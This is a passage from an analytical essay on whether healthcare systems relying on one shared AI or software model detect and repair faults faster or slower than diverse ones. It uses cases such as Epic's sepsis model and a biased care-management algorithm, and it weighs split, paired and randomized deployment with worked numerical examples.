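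The estimate fell as the data improved, partly because the first figure included women who had moved or died. The NHS eventually offered an extra screening to about 122,000 women. The Review found that around 5,000 women over nine years had missed an invitation they should have received, about 1% of the number Hunt announced. It mainly blamed mistakes by staff who had to enter the same details in two awkward computer systems, and delays that gradually lengthened the gap between screenings.

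How officials found the problem supports both sides. Until 2016, the records needed for invitations were held in 82 separate databases. New software then gave Public Health England, the agency that oversaw the programme's quality, its first national view of them. The agency saw that some units timed their invitations by a different method that was incompatible with a trial of screening at younger and older ages. It removed those units from the trial and asked for their data to check that they were now inviting the right women. During this work, staff noticed something odd about the ages at which some women stopped receiving invitations. They needed the pooled records to find the problem, but they were looking because some units worked differently from others.

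The Review judged that the women affected were too small a share of all those screened to show up in the routine annual statistics. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) describes a second lapse that the national figures were also unlikely to reveal. Between January and June 2018, 43,220 women did not receive letters inviting them to cervical screening. A hospital manager in the North East of England raised the alarm.

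Central control also spread a mistaken account of the fault. The trial's researchers had told Public Health England that their algorithm matched how the programme worked, but the agency kept to the 2013 wording. Women all over England then learned that they might have missed a screening, and local units worked evenings and weekends to see them.

Scotland's programme has its own software and did not share England's confusion, but England's false alarm led it to discover a separate fault. It audited its records only after the English announcement, and found that 1,762 women had not received their final invitation because small delays had built up over the years.

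### A flawed target that rival products shared

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The product used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the product underrated how ill Black patients were. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

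The researchers found this without pooling data from many sites, using one hospital's records of about 50,000 patients from 2013 to 2015. This required a second measure of need, which they took from diagnoses and laboratory results. The vendor could have checked its predictions against actual costs for years and found little wrong, because the product predicted costs well.

A rival product would probably not have exposed the flaw either. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. Doctors could refer patients with lower scores to the program, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the program had picked people at random from among those with similar scores. The share would have been 26.9% if it had picked the people with the worst predicted health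 from the same score groups.

The repair is better evidence for sharing a model. The vendor confirmed the finding on its own data for 3.7 million patients, then tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. At the same risk score, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The new version kept the algorithm's structure and inputs and changed only the prediction target. A single correction like this could help every customer, and Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the vendor would include an improved predictor in a future release. That was still a plan when they published, and customers would benefit only once the new version was installed.

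### A better sepsis alarm that many hospitals did not adopt

Epic's sepsis model shows how long that last step can take. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the University of Michigan's outside test, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, found 0.63, according to Contagion. Later tests elsewhere agreed with the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

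Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by identifying patients whom doctors were already treating.

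The Michigan team published its results in 2021, about three years after the release. Because every customer used the same model, one hospital's study informed all the others. But hundreds of hospitals had been running the alarm before then, and having so many users did not by itself reveal the weakness.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to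 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so hospitals can't safely share one.

Many customers stayed with the old version. In May 2025, 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to Epic's count, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. A hospital that installed version 1 in 2018 and was still running it in August 2025 had used it for longer after the Michigan results than before them. The vendor wrote the repair once, but each hospital had to retrain, check and install it, and some may have had good reasons to wait. In the exposure formula,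 the months between discovery and installation can matter more than the months before discovery.

### Faults that staff could not overlook

People notice a fault much sooner if it gives them extra work. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was running at 24 hospitals in four American health systems when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before each system's first case with those in the three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The patients had changed in all four systems at about the same time, while the model stayed the same.

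Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some were probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The hospital responded quickly because the extra alerts were a nuisance. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to miss more sepsis, there would have been fewer alerts and nothing to prompt the nurses to complain.

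A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike had even more obvious effects when it crashed computers around the world on 19 July 2024. The American Hospital Association (2024) told its members the same day that hospitals were reporting delayed, diverted and cancelled procedures, although some had noticed little or no effect. Researchers later found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined (34%). The association explained the following week that the cause was an undetected error in a routine configuration update, which affected millions of Microsoft computers.

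In the CrowdStrike outage, hospital staff could see that their screens had failed without using statistics. A correction was available on the first day, but hospitals had to restore many systems by hand. CrowdStrike's product is not a medical model, so the case is useful mainly as a contrast. When a triage tool wrongly sends heart attack patients to a pharmacy, the screens keep working and the wrong answers look just like the right ones.

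### How health services look for faults now

Incident reporting is the oldest method. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors by AI tools, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI said no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

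Someone must recognise that an output is wrong before they can report it. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common errors are. The 35% who were unsure are still a worry, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know. ECRI also ranked the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026.

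In the reporting example, the shared tool had an advantage because one investigator received all five reports about the same product. That advantage disappears if staff send reports to different bodies or leave out the model and version. An investigator would struggle to connect a report labelled only "AI triage error" with the other four.

Monitoring after deployment doesn't rely on staff to notice errors. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the new sepsis model's accuracy every week for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, and found no decline. But the results of these checks depend on what counts as a right answer. Under three established definitions of sepsis, the model's AUC over the whole period was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Monitoring with the wrong definition could show a flawed model as stable for years.

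Counting a model's outputs takes less work than checking them against the right answers. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients with sepsis alerts at the 24 hospitals stayed at 9% or 10%. It was 11% one week after the week of the first case, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. Hospitals could have noticed the rise by the second week from a simple chart of that share. A similar chart would not have revealed the errors in QRISK2, because they were there from the start and moved some scores up and others down.

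*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who develop, use or regulate AI in English healthcare. It uses the term "learning lag" for the risk that organisations run a system on a larger scale than they can analyse and learn from. Rapid growth in the number of products makes this more likely. American regulators had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to Baser, while their January 2025 guidance on managing such devices over their working lives was still a draft.

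Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few hospitals first. If CrowdStrike had tried its update on 5% of customers for a day, the other 95% would probably have escaped. A short trial is much less likely to catch silent errors. In the national triage example, a faulty update tried on 5% of patients would affect 25 people a month and lead to one report every 40 months. A one-month trial would almost certainly end without a report, and the vendor would then release the faulty update to everyone.

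Staged updates reveal more if analysts compare hospitals that have the new version with those that don't. Suppose 50 of the hundred hospitals in the earlier example, chosen at random, receive the bad update. In one month they would miss about 1,200 illnesses, and the other 50 would miss about 1,000. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, that gap is more than four standard deviations. An outside shock such as COVID-19 would affect both groups, so analysts would be less likely to mistake it for a software fault. The comparison works with a single vendor, but it can expose only errors that differ between the versions.

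### Weighing the cases

The cases differ far more in how long detection took than in how widely people had shared the system.

| Fault | Time to detection | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | About 7 years | Discovery by the vendor |
| Breast-screening specification | About 4 years | A check on units that timed invitations differently |
| Care-management algorithm | More than 5 years | Comparison of risk scores with actual illness |
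| Epic's first sepsis model | About 3 years | Comparison with a clinical definition of sepsis |
| Sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | 3 to 4 weeks | Complaints from nurses |
| CrowdStrike update | Same day | Computers stopped working |

None of the silent faults was detected quickly, despite the large number of users. Three were found when someone made a comparison that routine monitoring did not include. Critics of sharing are right that people need a differing result before they will question a familiar one, but here the differing results came from laboratory tests, a stricter definition of sepsis and clinics that followed another procedure, rather than from a rival vendor's model. In the care-management case, rival products would probably have agreed with the flawed one.

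The evidence on repair is more favorable to shared models. TPP corrected QRISK2 for every practice in about two months, and the care-management vendor showed that a single change of target could remove most of the measured bias. The sepsis model is an important exception because it needed work at every hospital. A central repair reaches everyone quickly only when the vendor controls the installed software.

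These cases can't show whether separate models would have done better or worse, because they include no comparable faults in products that only a few hospitals used. Such faults seldom lead to a parliamentary statement or a journal article. The Michigan researchers had good reason to test a model that hundreds of hospitals were using, but a single hospital might use and then replace a weak model without anyone measuring its accuracy. The cases also exclude shared faults that nobody has found yet, so the average time to detection is probably longer than the cases suggest.

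### Records that would settle the question

A health service would need a register of faults in both shared and separate models. It would record when each fault began, when someone first noticed it and how, when the vendor had a repair ready, and when each hospital installed it. It would also count the patients who received a wrong output, those whose care changed as a result, and those the hospital later traced. To work out how many patients a fault reached, the service would also need a second register of which model and version each hospital was running on each date.

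If people found faults in shared models at twice the rate of similar faults in separate ones, a study would need about 65 detected faults, split evenly between the two kinds of model, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Investigators would have to match the faults by severity and visibility, since a crash and a slightly low risk score are not comparable.

Planting faults would be a faster test. Engineers could run altered copies of a model in the background, where they could not affect care, and give the results to the teams that normally monitor it without saying which copies were faulty. Some teams would see one model's results from every hospital, and others would see several models' results from a few hospitals each. Comparing how long the teams took to find the faults would show whether pooled data or conflicting answers reveal a fault sooner. The service would still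 need the register to learn whether nurses, GPs or patients notice errors in ordinary care.

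## What diversity requirements would buy and what they would cost

At least seven measures could reduce a health system's dependence on one model. Lawmakers can cap any one supplier's share of the market. The health system can divide its hospitals between two models, run two models on every patient when the stakes are high, or combine several models in an ensemble. It can also draw lots among patients whose scores are close to a threshold, keep a second model on standby, or release updates to a few hospitals at a time. Each measure removes sharing at only some layers.

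| Rule | What would differ | What could still be the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one supplier's share | Company and contract, and usually the model | Training data, base model, definition of a right answer |
| Split deployment | Model weights from one hospital to another | Training data, base model, definition of a right answer |
| Paired deployment | Weights of the two models that judge each patient | The patient's input data, and any components both vendors use |
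| Ensemble | Weights of the models inside the tool | The rule for combining them, the threshold, the input data |
| Lottery near a threshold | Decisions about borderline patients | The model and all its larger errors |
| Standby model | The model available once someone has found a fault | Everything until then |
| Staggered updates | Software version, for a few days or weeks | Every fault that is older than the update |

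None of these rules changes what the models are trained to predict. If every vendor trains its sepsis alarm to predict antibiotic orders, a health system could adopt all seven rules and its alarms would still tend to miss the septic patients whom doctors overlook.

A market-share cap is probably the easiest rule to satisfy without adding diversity, because two companies can license the same model and sell it under different names. The rule would also have to specify how to measure share. Epic's records systems cover more than half of American acute care beds but fewer than half of the hospitals, so a 50% cap on records systems would restrict Epic if it counted beds but not if it counted hospitals.

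### Splitting a million patients between two models

An invented example shows what a split deployment might gain and lose. A health system sees 1,000,000 patients a year. Model A misses a serious illness in 2.0% of them, and model B would do so in 2.5%. Each model has a 10% chance per year of developing a hidden fault that raises its miss rate by 10 percentage points for six months.

If every hospital uses A, a fault affects 500,000 patients and causes 50,000 extra misses. With a 10% chance of a fault each year, the expected harm is 5,000 extra misses a year. If half the hospitals switch to B, a fault in either model affects 250,000 patients and causes 25,000 extra misses. Either model can fail, so the expected harm is still 2 × 10% × 25,000 = 5,000 extra misses a year. B is also less accurate, which adds 2,500 misses a year among the 500,000 patients it is used on.

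| Arrangement | Ordinary misses | Expected misses from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A everywhere | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Even split | 22,500 | 5,000 | 27,500 |
| Even split, faults last three months | 22,500 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| A everywhere with B running silently, faults last three months | 20,000 | 2,500 | 22,500 |

The split breaks even if conflicting results from different hospitals halve the time it takes to find a fault. In general, it breaks even when

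B's share of patients × accuracy gap = yearly chance of a fault × added misses × duration × fraction of that time saved,

with the duration in years. Both sides equal 0.25% in the example. If B judged only 10% of patients, its lower accuracy would cost 500 misses, and people would need to find faults only 10% sooner. If faults were ten times rarer, the expected harm from them would be 500 misses, and even finding every fault immediately could not make up for the 2,500 that an even split costs. Nobody has good figures for how often medical models develop hidden faults, so the case for a split rests on a number that a health system would have to guess.

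Running B in the background on A's patients, as in the last row of the table, is a better way to get faster detection. Analysts see two answers for the same person, and no patient depends on the weaker model. The health system would still have to pay for B and for people to investigate the disagreements.

The split reliably limits the damage from any one fault. If the models' faults are independent, the chance of 50,000 extra misses in a year falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of at least one fault rises from 10% to 19%. The health system therefore trades rare, large failures for smaller ones that happen almost twice as often. If half of each model's faults came from a component they share, the chance of 50,000 extra misses would fall only to about 5%.

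### Judging every patient twice

A paired deployment can reduce the expected number of misses as well as the size of the worst failure. Suppose both models are run on all 1,000,000 patients, and doctors follow up an alarm from either one. If the models' errors were independent, both would miss the same illness in only 500 patients. In the commercial datasets that Toups and colleagues examined, joint failures were often about half as common as the best system's failures, which would mean 10,000 joint misses here. If each model also catches half the extra misses caused by a fault in the other, faults add an expected 5,000 misses, for a total of 15,000, compared with 25,000 for A alone.

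Adding a second model would produce more false alarms. Suppose each model wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of patients, and half of one model's false alarms concern the same people as the other's. If an alarm from either model counts, false alarms rise from 50,000 to 75,000, or 2.5 extra for every miss avoided. The second model also has to make 100 assessments for every miss avoided, which may take few resources if software does the work, but not if many of them create work for a doctor. Requiring both models to raise an alarm would reduce false alarms to 25,000, but ordinary misses would rise to 35,000.

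A health system should compare the pair with model A alone, set to a more sensitive threshold. If A alone could also avoid 10,000 misses with 25,000 more false alarms, the second model would add only its protection against faults. Paired deployment therefore makes most sense where a miss is far worse than a false alarm and the models' errors overlap little. A buyer can check that overlap only by running both models on the same patients.

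### When bunched harm is worse

The even split leaves the expected number of misses from faults unchanged, so limiting the size of each failure is worth 2,500 extra misses only if 50,000 misses at once do more damage than the same number spread over several years. The clearest reason they might is limited treatment capacity. Suppose the health system discovers a fault and can treat 2,000 extra patients a month. Treating 50,000 people would take 25 months, with an average wait of a little over a year. Treating 25,000 would take half as long, with half the average wait, so the total time patients spend waiting would fall by three-quarters.

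A split limits the queue only if patients can move to hospitals that used the other model. If A's hospitals are all in the south and B's are all in the north, a fault in A leaves 25,000 people waiting for southern hospitals, which have half the national capacity, and the last of them still waits 25 months. Neighbouring hospitals would therefore need to use different models.

Recalling patients creates a similar problem, because nobody knows at first which patients the faulty model misjudged. Staff may have to check all 500,000 whom it assessed during the six months. At ten minutes per record, that would take about 50 people a year. With a split, each fault requires half as many checks, and hospitals that used the other model can lend staff. Staff can also run the other model on the old records to decide which patients to contact first, provided it doesn't have the same fault. Over many years,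 though, the average number of records to check is the same with or without a split.

Bunching also matters when there is no alternative, because if every hospital uses A, switching it off leaves all of them without a tool on the same day. A standby model would let them continue with about 400 more misses a month than a working A, whereas leaving the faulty A running would add more than 8,000. The standby has to be free of the same fault. The QRISK2 website was, because the errors lay in the link to the records system and not in the formula.

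Loss of trust is harder to predict. Patients who hear that a national tool has failed may avoid it even after the vendor repairs it, and they may have no other tool to use. But a split roughly doubles the number of years in which some tool fails, and many patients won't know or care which brand failed.

Some harms are no worse when many people suffer them at once. A patient whose cancer a model missed is just as badly off if it missed 25,000 others or 50,000, unless the larger number delays treatment. One large fault may be easier to handle than several small ones, because it needs only one investigation, one repair and one set of letters to patients.

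### Lotteries for borderline patients

A health system can vary its decisions without buying a second model by randomizing some of them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that allocating scarce resources fairly often requires chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's view that a lottery respects everyone's claim to a scarce good, even the claims of those who lose, because everyone had a chance. They add that decision-makers who always choose the same people never find out how the others would have done.

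Creel prefers lotteries run by individual firms to a mixture of fixed algorithms, according to Hedden and Raghavan. Jain and colleagues support randomization where only one algorithm is in use, or where different designs still produce the same results. They would randomize only where differences are too small for the model to measure reliably, so that the decision-maker loses nothing on average.

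A care-management program with 100 places could fill some of them by lottery. If 80 patients clearly need a place most and the model can't reliably rank the next 40, each of those 40 would get a 50% chance at one of the remaining 20 places. A fixed ranking might reject the same person every year, but someone who entered three such lotteries would have only a 12.5% chance of losing all of them. Doctors could also compare winners with losers, as in a randomised trial, to measure how much the program helps.

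A lottery doesn't help a patient whose score is far too low, because that patient never enters the draw. It also doesn't suit most diagnosis and triage, where giving one patient a correct answer doesn't deprive another of one. If a model's output leaves unclear whether chest pain is an emergency, deciding by chance would only add errors. Sending every such patient to a clinician would be safer.

### More models from the same data

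Creel and Hellman favour a law against any single company or its algorithms dominating hiring or lending. They suggest that such a law would be the simplest remedy in principle, but warn that it may not be enough if rival companies train on the same data.

Creel and Hellman's example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that developers use to train and compare image classifiers. Many of the winning models in its annual competition share flaws that come from the collection, such as relying on background texture. Classifiers trained on it have mistaken a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion, and a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair for a manhole cover. They expect shared flaws like these to be more common in other fields. Labelling a tumour takes an expert, unlike labelling a squirrel, so medical companies have fewer datasets to choose from and are more likely to use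 the same ones.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* formalizes this warning as a theorem. In the proof, one rare type of patient is sick, and the training data happen to include nobody of that type. A model therefore cannot distinguish that type from the healthy types that are also missing from the data.

1. A model could catch the sick type by guessing that many unseen types are sick, but most of those guesses would be wrong and would count against its accuracy.
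2. If each model may be wrong about at most 1% of the population, it can make only a few such guesses.
3. Even 49 models together can cover less than half of the unseen types, so they will probably all miss the sick one.

More data is the only remedy in this case. The paper concludes that running several models gives "false security" on such cases unless they are trained on independent data. The theorem describes a worst case, though, and different models can still correct errors caused by randomness in training.

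A health system could create some independence by giving two vendors separate halves of its records. The paper cites a proof that, for some kinds of learning, two models trained on separate halves can both fail on the same case less often than one model trained on all the records fails. The proof assumes that some rule the models could learn fits every case perfectly, which is seldom true of medical data. Each model has less data to learn from, so a patient assessed by only one of them may be worse off. Separate halves are therefore better suited to running both models on every patient than to assigning each patient to one model.

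### What buyers choose when they are free to choose

Local choice of suppliers has produced limited variety in England. In 2023, NHS England set up a £21 million fund for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, and let regional imaging networks choose their own suppliers from an approved list. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) covers ten of the eleven networks. Six had chosen one company, three had chosen another, and one was still deciding. Limiting each company to half of the nine networks that had decided would have forced two to switch.

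The networks had similar needs and used similar methods. NHS England gave them a template for the specification, and all ten scored bids mainly on quality and price. None of the criteria that Ramsay and colleagues list gave credit for choosing a different product from a neighbouring network. Hospitals varied more in how they used the tools. Some networks planned to use AI on all chest scans, others only on scans of GP patients and outpatients, and minimum ages ranged from 16 to 40. Clinicians were also trained to make their own assessment before reading the AI report, which could keep them as a partly independent check.

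Local choice took a lot of work. NHS England had expected the tools to be in use by December 2023, but the first hospitals started in April 2024, and only 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by that November. A related study by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) found that networks struggled to get time from overstretched clinicians and had to deal with the reactions of suppliers that were not chosen. A single national contract would have avoided some of this, but each trust would still have had to connect the software to its own systems and get local approval.

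A flaw in one product could affect more patients as the programme expands to every trust by 2029. NHS hospitals perform more than seven million chest X-rays a year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). If one supplier's product read two-thirds of them, matching its share of the nine networks, a flaw that affected 1 in 1,000 images would affect about 4,700 a year.

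Digital Health News' *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026) describes a much larger purchasing scheme that also leaves the choice open. NHS organisations will be able to use it to buy AI from many suppliers between 2027 and 2035. It has eight categories and is open to small companies. Buyers can hold a short competition or award a contract directly, so most hospitals could still buy the same product even with a long list of approved suppliers. Suppliers that win places in two or more categories automatically qualify for another category covering combined products, which may help the larger companies.

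In the United States, some hospitals seem to be deliberately reducing the variety of their AI vendors. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) quotes the head of a billing company who often hears executives call their organisations "Epic-first", meaning that they view other vendors differently if Epic offers a function or plans to soon. He said hospitals prefer a large integrated supplier when its product is nearly equivalent. The article relies on consultants and vendors and doesn't count how many hospitals have dropped products. Still, the preference makes sense for each hospital, because it pays the full cost of managing an extra vendor while most of the benefit of variety goes to patients elsewhere.

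### A shared place to test several models

A health system can reduce the cost of using a variety of AI tools by sharing the computer systems needed to test them. According to the UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*, NHS England is building a cloud platform that will hold several AI tools and connect them securely to every trust. Studies at several trusts have needed a separate system at each one, at a cost of up to £3.5 million per study. The government expects the platform to save £2 million to £3 million per study, and in 2025 it planned for research use in 2027.

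Such a platform would make it much easier to run a second model silently on the same images. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If researchers ran rival tools on the same mammograms and published the cases that both tools in a pair got wrong, health systems would learn which pairs are worth buying.

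The platform would also add a shared layer. If the platform cropped images incorrectly or attached them to the wrong patients, every model on it would receive the same bad input. A hospital that relied on two models would then need a way to check the images before they reached the platform.

### What regulation does to the number of suppliers

Regulation can unintentionally make a market less varied. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that rules covering medical AI throughout its working life are creating barriers to entry and concentrating the market. The firm writes that hospitals used to choose clinical software mainly by performance, price and how well it worked with their other systems, but increasingly consider only vendors that already comply with the rules. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of hospitals, while a new one may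 have only a few customers.

ArentFox Schiff also cites a proposal by Gerke and colleagues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate whole systems, including how AI tools interact with staff and patients, instead of only individual devices. The firm says regulators have not fully adopted this view. Reviewing one device can't reveal correlated errors because it doesn't show whether the device fails on the same patients as competing devices. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, ask applicants to analyse what happens if a common cause disables a system and its backup together.

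Jain and colleagues propose that regulators audit how often the same people get bad results across a sector. They think regulators can measure this better than individual organisations, because no firm can see whom its competitors reject. They also propose that regulators consider using competition law where direct competitors rely on one algorithm. Their examples come from hiring and housing. A health regulator would need records of what each model decided about the same patients, along with the correct diagnoses.

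### Objections to requiring a second model

A rule might force hospitals to buy a worse product. In the earlier example, a gap of half a percentage point caused 2,500 extra misses a year, and a larger gap would cause more. Supporters can argue that the rule only needs to apply when a second model is nearly as accurate as the best one, and that a guaranteed share of the market keeps a competitor available as a standby. But paying the competitor to run its model silently could also keep it in business, without exposing patients to its weaker results.

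Using more models also leaves less monitoring data on each. A fault that raised model A's miss rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would produce an excess of three standard deviations in about two months if A served every patient in the country, about four months if it served half of them, and about 21 months if it served a tenth. Comparing A with the other model, or running both models on everyone's records, may make up for the lost data. The problem grows with each model added, so it is a stronger objection to requiring ten suppliers than to requiring two.

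Unequal care is a harder objection to answer. With an even split, patients at B's hospitals would suffer 12,500 ordinary misses and those at A's hospitals 10,000, only because of where they live. This is easier to defend while nobody knows which model is better, especially if the health system assigns models to hospitals at random and learns from the results. But if the correct diagnoses became known quickly, a month of data would usually show that A was better. Officials would then have to tell half the country that it was getting the weaker model to guard against a fault that might never occur. Paired deployment and silent running avoid this problem because every patient gets the same protection.

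The last objection is that the diversity may exist only in name. Writing about teams of AI agents, the Gradient Institute (2026) warns that when similar models agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, and the failure looks like confirmation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows why a shared base model can have this effect. As a hypothetical example, a base model might have a 10% chance of coming out of training with a blind spot for a certain kind of patient. Products built on it would miss 60% of these patients if it has the blind spot and 2% if it doesn't, for an average of 7.8%. The chance that two products both miss such a patient is 0.6% if their base models were trained separately and 3.6% if they share one, although each product is equally accurate in both cases.

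A rule could require vendors to disclose their base models, training data and prediction targets, but disclosure alone doesn't show how often two products fail together. Jain and colleagues' standard requires decision-makers to be different in their outcomes, "not merely different in organization name". In the split-deployment example, if every fault came from a shared base model, both products would fail at once. The chance of 50,000 extra misses would still be 10%, there would be no conflicting results to reveal the fault, and B's lower accuracy would add 2,500 misses every year.
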